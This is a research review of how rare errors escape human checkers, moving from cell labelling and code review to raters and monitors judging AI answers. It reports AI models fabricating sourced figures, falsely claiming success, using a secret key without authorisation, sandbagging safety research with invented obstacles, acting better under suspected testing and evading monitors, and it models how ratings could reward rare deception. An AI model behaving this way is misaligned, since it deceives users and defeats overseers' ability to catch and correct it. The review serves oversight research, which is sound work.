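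Majority voting is a poor way to combine the answers of strict workers. Suppose that seven independent workers each recognise 48.9% of blasts and wrongly call 5% of the other cells blasts. At 10% prevalence, a cell that three of the seven call a blast has about a 90% chance of being one, but a majority vote rejects it. Accepting three votes instead of four would cut the miss rate from 52% to 25%, with false alarms on only about 0.4% of the other cells. Each worker has already allowed for the rarity of blasts before voting, and requiring four votes allows for it again. Real workers tend to miss the same difficult cells, so the gain would be smaller than this, and a company would have to know its workers' error rates to choose the right number of votes.

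### Gold items with more targets

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. (Two of the researchers list Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, as an affiliation.) A third of the cells each worker saw were gold items, whose correct answers the platform knew. Workers got feedback only on these, and only these counted towards their contest rank. The other two thirds were "unlabelled" cells, which represented the work a customer pays for. The researchers knew the correct answers to these too, but never showed those answers to the workers.

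The app's users were randomly assigned to four groups, and 290 of them finished at least 200 cells. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled cells in every group, but their share of the gold items was 20% in two groups and 50% in the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to rate how likely the cell was to be a blast.

When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individual workers missed around 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, workers missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The error rates shifted in the same way for the combined answers of nine workers and for image-recognition models trained on those answers.

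The extra blasts raised the share of blasts among all the cells a worker saw only from 20% to 30%. But half of the cells with feedback were now blasts, and workers probably judged how common blasts were mostly from the cells with feedback, as people seem to have done in Wolfe's experiments with bursts of frequent targets. A labelling company can make this change cheaply, because it already chooses its gold items and doesn't have to change the customer's data.

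If half the gold items are targets, a worker's score on them doesn't show how many targets that worker misses when only 20% of items are targets. Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of gold items, one with the real prevalence for monitoring workers and one with extra targets for giving them feedback.

### Asking for probabilities and correcting them

When blasts made up 20% of the gold items, a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaging nine probability estimates and calling a cell a blast if the average was above 50% missed far fewer, although individual workers did about equally well with either kind of answer. Yes-or-no votes don't record how sure people are. If three workers think a cell is 90% likely to be a blast and six think it is 35% likely, the vote is six to three against, but the average is 53%.

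People's probabilities can be systematically too high or too low, and the gold items make it possible to correct them. Epping and colleagues did this with a formula that turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

ln(f(p)/(1 − f(p))) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

The constant β moves every answer up or down, and α stretches the answers away from 50% or squeezes them towards it. A computer picks the values that best fit the right answers to the gold items.

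Correcting each worker separately made the misses much worse. Individual miss rates rose to 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%.

| Answers, with 20% blasts among the gold items | Misses by one worker | Misses by nine workers together |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | well below 28% |
| Probability, corrected for each worker | 58% | about 55% |
| Probability, corrected for each worker and then for the group | – | about 9% |

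Signal detection theory predicts the jump to 58%. A worker who misses 37.5% of targets and raises false alarms on 12.5% of other items has a d′ of about 1.5. At 20% prevalence, the criterion that minimises this worker's total errors gives a miss rate of about 58% and a false alarm rate of about 5%. The miss rate is this high because a worker who has trouble recognising blasts, and knows that only one cell in five is a blast, should seldom be more than 50% sure that a cell is one. The correction apparently moved the workers close to this criterion, and their total errors fell from roughly 17% of cells to 14%.

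But nine workers who each half suspect a blast are much stronger evidence than one. Averaging their probabilities doesn't reflect this, because the average can never be higher than the most confident worker's answer. Among the cells with a group average between 29% and 43%, about three quarters were blasts. Epping and colleagues therefore fitted the formula again, to the group's averages on the gold items. With α = 3 and β = 2.8 (invented values that fit those cells), a group average of 36% becomes about 75%, while an average of 10% drops to 2%. Misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms were still only about 3%.

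The trained models mostly copied the labels. A model trained on the yes-or-no majorities missed 24% of blasts in new pictures, slightly fewer than the 28% missing from its labels. Models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. All the models gave less accurate probabilities than the labels they were trained on.

This is the strongest evidence that low prevalence can affect an AI system through its training labels, and that a company can reduce the effect. The size of the improvement is less certain. Epping and colleagues made their 100 data sets for each method by resampling the same workers' answers, so the narrow confidence intervals mostly reflect variation from resampling, not how much the results would vary with another few hundred workers. A prevalence of 20% is also not very low. At 0.1%, a gold set with the same prevalence as the real work would need 100,000 items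 to include 100 targets. A company could use a gold set with a higher proportion of targets and adjust β for the difference, but only if it already had a good estimate of the true prevalence.

Like bursts and probe trials, the correction depends on known items that resemble the rest of the work. Here the known items and the rest came from the same collection of photographs, so the experiment didn't test the correction on a new kind of target.

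### Automation bias

Unlike a labeller, someone who checks an AI system's work starts with the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. The target is an error by the AI, and a miss means accepting that error. Besides the effects of rarity, the checker may be subject to automation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confirmation Bias* as assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to information that contradicts it.

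Concerns about people's ability to oversee machines predate modern AI. According to the history in *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. In the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman's group studied how people become complacent and monitor automation less when it is reliable.

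A machine that works perfectly until it fails once is the extreme case of low prevalence. Its failure is hard to study, like an unexpected tumour on a lung scan, because each observer can provide only one useful answer.

### Programmers reviewing an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks. A coding agent, an AI system that edits the program itself, wrote the code for each task. The code was correct in two tasks. It had a silent defect in two others, where it broke one of the written requirements but still passed the automatic checks. It failed the checks in the remaining two, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

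Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Rarity can't be the reason, because four in six tasks had a defect, and the code was wrong in half of the tasks that passed the checks.

Most of the misses happened because people never ran the test that would have exposed the defect.

| How the review of a silent defect ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
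| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the code met | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), people had no evidence of the defect in front of them. Similarly, people had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses in Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking experiment. But a baggage screener can search an image from one side to the other, whereas a code reviewer has to think of what might be wrong. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would probably not reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would.

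The defects also varied a lot in difficulty. People fixed the refund problem in 75% of attempts, but only 8% fixed a timetable program that merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but each group had only six or seven people. How often people delegated work to AI agents made no detectable difference.

People were no less confident when they were wrong. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. This difference doesn't show that more time would have led them to fix the others, because finding and repairing a defect takes time.

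Expectations may still have mattered. Participants had no reason to suppose that half of the code that passed its checks would be wrong, and it presumably isn't in most people's daily work. One of 12 other AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing well. In the experiment, participants learned after three tasks how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. But practice could also have helped, and as many people made extra checks before the feedback as after it, though the later checks were better aimed.

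Visible failures may also put people on guard for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the finding needs to be repeated with more people before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it would resemble the effect of bursts of frequent targets in luggage searches, which also wore off quickly.

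### Teachers, video ratings and patient messages

People can let an AI's mistake stand even when the evidence is in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair score was 8, and others saw one, so it was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own scores.

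When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The researchers report that the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and where they worked. Without those adjustments, it was 14% larger. The teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place when they thought it came from a colleague, and slightly more when they thought it came from an AI.

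When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou as saying that people read strictness in an AI as competence but don't give a lenient one the same benefit of the doubt. The paper's evidence for this explanation is weak. It reports that teachers considered the human grader more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case, but its analysis of the harsh case treats the AI label as raising the grader's perceived ability. Teachers also gave these opinions after choosing a score, so they may have been justifying it.

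The experiment shows that the source of an answer can affect how much experts correct it, at least for harsh grades. It does not test the effect of rarity, because each teacher saw one score, which was always wrong. Teachers also had little reason to be careful, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

The size of an error also affects how often people detect it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. Experts checked its ratings, about a quarter of which had planted errors. They detected 29% of the 2-point errors, 41% of the 3-point errors and 55% of the 4-point errors. They therefore missed nearly half of the largest errors, even though errors were common.

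Experts seldom revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% of the time when it had a planted error. The researchers interpret this as a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, but an expert whose own rating was sound would be right to keep it when the AI was wrong.

Doctors face the same task when an AI drafts their replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In pilot schemes, clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it, and few used the feature much. The edits show that clinicians read the drafts, but they can shorten a message and soften its tone while leaving a wrong dose in it. Counting edits therefore can't replace planting known errors and counting how many clinicians miss.

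### Evaluators who know that the AI is usually right

A person who knows that an AI is mostly right has a good reason to accept answers they can't judge. Recchia and colleagues tested what happens in this situation. They work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

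GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it, so after hours of research they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. Experts on the topics considered fewer than half of GPT-4's research questions useful.

Research even made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and concluded it was right. This reasoning is partly sound. If 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and cast doubt on 5% of right ones, then finding no problem should raise confidence in an answer from 75% to about 80%. But confidence should drop sharply when research exposes a wrong answer, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall.

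Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Another possibility is that GPT-4 got questions wrong where easily found sources are misleading, since it had learned from similar text. The research was still of some use, as confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

The low prevalence of errors and the difficulty of detecting them make each other worse. If an evaluator can barely tell wrong answers from right ones (d′ = 0.5) and half of the AI's answers are wrong, the policy that minimizes the evaluator's mistakes misses 40% of the wrong answers. If a quarter are wrong, it misses 97%, because the evaluator's doubts are rarely strong enough to outweigh the AI's record. Deferring to the AI may be reasonable for this evaluator, but it provides no oversight.

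Deferring to the AI can also make a method of oversight look better than it is. In a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to an AI model answered hard factual questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues later found in the transcripts that conversations that led to right answers were shorter than those that led to wrong ones (4.5 turns against 5.6). They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This raises the score without anyone catching an error outside their own knowledge, and the benefit shrinks as the AI comes to know everything the person knows.

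People also adopt an AI's wrong answers when it is wrong most of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them (62%) wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Nothing suggests that they knew how unreliable the model was on those questions.

### Experiments that vary how often the AI is wrong

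None of these experiments on checking AI output varied how often the AI made mistakes, so they cannot show how much more often people miss mistakes when they are rare. A limited search found no experiment that did so and measured how many of the mistakes people caught, though one may well exist.

The nearest experiment is in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). Each of 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had succeeded as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids therefore fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants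 would have had to write their own instructions for the tool, which might explain why even the highest bids were low. The experiment showed everyone which diagrams were wrong, so it measured how much people trusted the tool, not how well they could spot its errors.

Other studies come close to testing this. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) varied how accurately an AI spotted people in pictures and how many pictures its mistakes affected, but asked participants to rate the AI. They rated it at around 70 when it had missed people who were barely visible, and at 95 when it had missed nobody. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of an AI trained either on balanced data or on data with too many dengue cases. People were worse at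 judging when to rely on the AI trained on unbalanced data. Unbalanced training data changes which mistakes the AI makes as well as how many.

One practical obstacle to studying rare flaws is time. Dissanayake's programmers spent nearly six minutes on a silent defect even when they missed it. If one program in 50 were defective, each programmer would need to review code for almost five hours to be shown one defect. Recchia's freelancers, at 20 minutes a question, would need about 17 hours.

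## Whether raters will miss rare deceptive AI answers

Raters, the people who judge AI output to train or check a model, should miss a larger share of deceptive answers when deception is rare than when it is common, as screeners do with knives and radiologists do with cancers. A deceptive answer creates a false belief that the AI system has grounds to know is false, and such answers seem to be rare. Without an experiment that varies how often an AI deceives people, this is only an inference from analogy. It depends on how rare deceptive answers are and how closely checking an answer resembles searching a bag.

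### How rare deceptive answers are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the new model in September, has some of the most detailed recent figures. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn and had the new model write that turn, while another AI imitated the tools the model tried to use. An AI monitor then read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

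The monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3, or 0.063% of tasks (about one in 1,600), and none at severity 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged another 13.62% of tasks, about one in seven, at severity 1 or 2. Typical low-severity cases are overstating confidence and claiming success that the model hadn't achieved.

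OpenAI counted 11 kinds of misbehaviour together, so neither figure is a rate of deception. The four severe cases it describes are all unauthorised actions, such as using a service's secret key to read Slack messages, and none is a false statement to the user. Severe deception is therefore probably rarer than one in 1,600. Mild deception may be common, because it includes false reports of success, which a rater would need to catch. The prevalence depends on what counts as a target, as it does with guns and penknives at a checkpoint.

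The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the task. In an earlier simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model, did something users would strongly object to in about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On the 54,218 tasks, it did so in one in 740. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. For ordinary conversations, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) charts misbehaviour rates on axes marked from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns. For that work, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools.

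AI graders did most of this counting, so the rates leave out any deception the graders missed. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo considers Astra's low rates weak evidence about how it behaves in general.

Deception does not fall with every new model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. One deceptive answer per 1,000 is a convenient round figure for calculations,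 but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

### How checking an answer differs from searching a bag

A baggage screener judges one picture at a time, but raters who help to train a model often see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. If one answer is deceptive, the other is honest, and the rater has to pick the more honest one, rarity matters much less, because a rater who expects no deception expects none from either answer. In the signal detection model, the rater chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), whatever the prevalence. An evaluator with a d′ of 0.5, who can miss nearly every wrong answer when judging answers one at a time, would be right 64% of the time. Taylor and colleagues removed the low-prevalence effect in a similar way, by having people pick the item most like the target.

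Comparing two answers makes raters less likely to miss a deceptive one, but only if they compare the answers' honesty. They usually choose the answer they think is better overall, and an answer that claims success may look better than one that admits failure. Comparison also doesn't help when both answers contain the same falsehood, which can easily happen if the same model wrote them.

A rater focused on helpfulness may not be looking for deception. Narrow instructions probably make raters miss more deceptive answers, much as they made radiologists miss a breast tumour on a lung scan. But a developer could fix this by adding a question about honesty.

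A deceptive answer can look exactly like an honest one, whereas a gun has a characteristic shape even if a laptop hides part of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It couldn't find the figures, so it made some up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. Someone who doesn't look up the source can't tell such an answer from a true one, which makes misses more likely at any prevalence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

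The rater therefore has to decide what to check, and rarity may affect this decision much as it affects how long people search a bag. If one of an answer's 20 claims is false, a rater who checks five at random has a 25% chance of checking the false one. A rater who expects no deception and checks only two has a 10% chance. Dissanayake's programmers missed silent defects mostly because they didn't check for them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

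Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer, even if they read it carefully. In the framework for human oversight that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. Both affect d′, and rarity causes more misses when d′ is low. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and raters treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a rater with a d′ of 2.5 who uses the best criterion for these conditions finds 63% of the deceptive answers, while one with a d′ of 1 who does the same finds under 4%. Even experts can do worse with an AI's help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

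Raters seldom learn which deceptive answers they missed. In laboratory experiments, the shift towards "no" was smaller without feedback and sometimes reversed, which suggests that raters are less likely to miss deceptive answers than the baggage experiments imply. Because deception has no sharp boundary, raters might even start to count honest mistakes as deception.

Like airport screeners, raters may well get feedback only on what they flag. In an invented example, 1% of answers are deceptive, and a rater with a d′ of 2.5 knows this and minimises total errors. She finds 28% of the deceptive answers. If she assumes she has found them all, she will think only 0.28% of answers are deceptive, flag answers less readily and find 14% of the deceptive ones. Deception will then seem rarer still. Real raters won't follow this calculation exactly, but this kind of feedback would push them towards more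 misses.

Raters who defer to a usually reliable AI are also more likely to miss deceptive answers, with or without feedback. A deceptive answer that nobody notices looks like a good one and improves the AI's apparent record. The AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others didn't notice at the time that they were checking less.

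Raters' deference to the AI may well have a larger effect than their lack of feedback. People who were told that abnormal blood cells were rare needed more evidence to call a cell abnormal, even without feedback. Raters who believe that an AI rarely deceives have a similar reason to need more evidence before calling an answer deceptive.

### Finding one case and stopping every case

How much these misses matter depends on why a developer uses raters. The developer may want to find out whether its model ever deceives people, or to stop each deceptive answer before it does harm.

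As an illustration, suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, that raters check answers chosen at random, and that they notice each deceptive one with probability h, independently of the others. The probability of finding at least one in n reviews is

1 − (1 − h/1,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when n is about 3,000/h. The hit rates in the table come from the 2005 baggage experiment, at 50% and 1% prevalence.

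| Hit rate | Reviews needed to find one deceptive answer (95% probability) | Deceptive answers missed in a million reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | about 3,200 | 70 |
| 70% | about 4,300 | 300 |

With the lower hit rate, raters need a third more reviews to discover that the model deceives people, but they let through more than four times as many deceptive answers. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a much smaller problem for finding evidence of deception than for blocking every deceptive answer. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which can halt or correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at behaviour across many tasks and may lead to retraining. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was systemic oversight, because the company didn't need to catch every deceptive answer to see that the model had a problem.

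False alarms can take more work than the extra reviews. If 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and raters flag 70% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, 1,000 reviews produce about 50 false flags and 0.7 real ones, so about 1.4% of the flags are real. The 4,300 reviews would produce about 215 false flags and three real ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

A looser criterion would produce more false flags. A 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate imply a d′ of about 2.2. With the same d′, a rater who found 93% of deceptive answers would have a false alarm rate of about 24%. The raters would need only 3,200 reviews, but would raise nearly 800 false flags. A developer that only wants to know whether its model deceives people may therefore do better with strict raters, at least if investigating a flag takes much longer than reading an answer.

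The calculation doesn't hold if some kinds of deception are undetectable. If half of the deceptive answers are impossible for raters to notice, their overall hit rate halves and they need twice as many reviews. Even then, they may find a clumsy lie and miss a subtler kind. If they can't notice any deceptive answers, no number of reviews is enough. Raters also need proportionally more reviews when deceptive answers are rarer. At one in 100,000, even raters with a 93% hit rate would need over 320,000 reviews. And if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, reviews of test answers will underestimate how often it deceives real users.

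### When ratings reward rare deception

Misses can also change how often a model deceives people, if developers train it to earn high ratings. Another illustration shows how. Suppose that a deceptive answer gains g rating points over an honest one if the rater doesn't notice the deception, and loses L points if the rater does. With a hit rate of h, the average change in rating is

(1 − h)g − hL

Deception raises an AI's average score when h, the share of deceptive answers that raters notice, is below g/(g + L), where g is the gain from an unnoticed deception and L is the loss from a noticed one. If the gain is one point and the loss is two, deception raises the average score whenever raters notice less than a third of it.

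The next table uses these values and a rater with a d′ of 2.5 who minimises total errors and knows how common deception is.

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Hit rate | Average change in rating from deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | −1.7 |
| 10% | 64% | −0.9 |
| 1% | 28% | +0.2 |
| 0.1% | 7% | +0.8 |

Ratings penalize deception when more than about 1.5% of answers are deceptive and reward it when fewer are. Training on these ratings alone would therefore tend to bring the share of deceptive answers to about 1.5%, whether it started higher or lower.

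The result depends on hit rates falling very low, but in the 2005 experiment they fell only from 93% to 70%. At those rates, rare deception would be rewarded on average and frequent deception penalised only if the gain from an undetected lie were between about 2.3 and 13 times the loss from a detected one. That seems unlikely where raters punish lies severely. Hit rates below a third are plausible mainly for deception that raters are bad at recognising or have no reason to check for.

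A developer could increase the penalty. With a gain g of one point and a loss L of 99, deception would raise the model's expected reward only if raters noticed less than 1% of it. But if only 1.4% of flags are real, nearly all of the penalties would fall on honest answers. The model might then learn to avoid whatever makes raters suspicious, including surprising but true statements. False alarms also make honesty less rewarding, so if raters wrongly flag a share f of honest answers, the hit rate needed to deter deception rises to (g + fL)/(g + L).

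Other assumptions could also fail. Deception has no advantage if raters like an honest "I couldn't find this" as much as an invented figure. Raters may not know that deception has become rarer, in which case their hit rate needn't fall. Developers also don't rely on ratings alone. OpenAI, for instance, says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. A fixed automated grader wouldn't become more reluctant to flag deception because it was rare, though it could still reward any kinds it failed to recognise.

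The kinds of deception probably matter more than the overall rate. If raters notice 90% of false claims about test results but only 10% of invented sources, training would reduce false claims and encourage invented sources. Observers would notice less deception even if the total hadn't fallen.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring in its evaluation, because it suggested that people would notice more serious problems too. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, said he wasn't encouraged when several misbehaviours went from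 common in GPT-5.6 to almost absent in Astra. Better training could equally explain the fall, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell whether a model behaves better or has learned to evade detection.

### Sending suspicious answers to raters first

Instead of checking answers at random, raters can check those that a monitor flags as suspicious, much as AI triage does with mammograms. Deception would then be more common among the answers they read. Suppose that a monitor flags 80% of deceptive answers and 2% of honest ones. Of a million answers, 1,000 of them deceptive, it would flag about 20,800, including 800 deceptive ones. Prevalence among the flagged answers would be 3.8%, and raters would have 98% fewer answers to read.

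This is a strong objection to the simple inference from baggage screening, because deceptive answers would be much less rare among those the monitor flags for raters. But no rater would see the 200 deceptive answers that the monitor didn't flag. If raters recognised 85% of the other 800, the monitor and raters together would stop 680 of the 1,000. To stop more, the developer would have to improve the monitor or have people check some unflagged answers, of which only about one in 4,900 would be deceptive.

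How well cases are selected for human review can matter more than how accurate the AI is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of results reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Even 29.6% is a lot of human review for a modest target.

### Monitors that don't tire

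An AI monitor doesn't get bored after 10,000 honest answers, and its threshold stays where its developers set it. The breast-screening records suggest that tiredness may affect trained readers less than people once thought, but cost matters a great deal. An AI can read all 54,218 tasks, which would take a team of people months.

Monitors can also miss misleading answers. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks, or reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the monitors raised no flag for misalignment and the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In a test with matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the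 task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, but a false report of an obstacle is misleading whatever its cause.

Astra also puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought than Sol did, and it can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. A monitor that learns from human labels may miss the same things the labellers missed, as the image-recognition models did in Epping and colleagues' experiment. Automated checking avoids the problem of tiredness, but it doesn't guarantee a high hit rate, and its failures may all be of the same kind.

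### Whether the effect carries over to reading

The analogy may also fail because reading differs from visual search. Raters usually read an answer from beginning to end, so they are unlikely to miss an error because they never looked at it. They also spend longer on an answer than screeners do on a bag, which gives them time to correct a hasty key press. Incomplete searches and hasty key presses may therefore matter much less in rating than they do in the laboratory.

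When flaws are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one. This effect is more likely than early quitting to carry over to rating AI answers because it doesn't depend on searching. It also appeared when people judged single blood cells, and signal detection theory predicts it for any uncertain decision. Early quitting may carry over too, since a rater can read every sentence and still stop before opening the source that would show one of them to be false.
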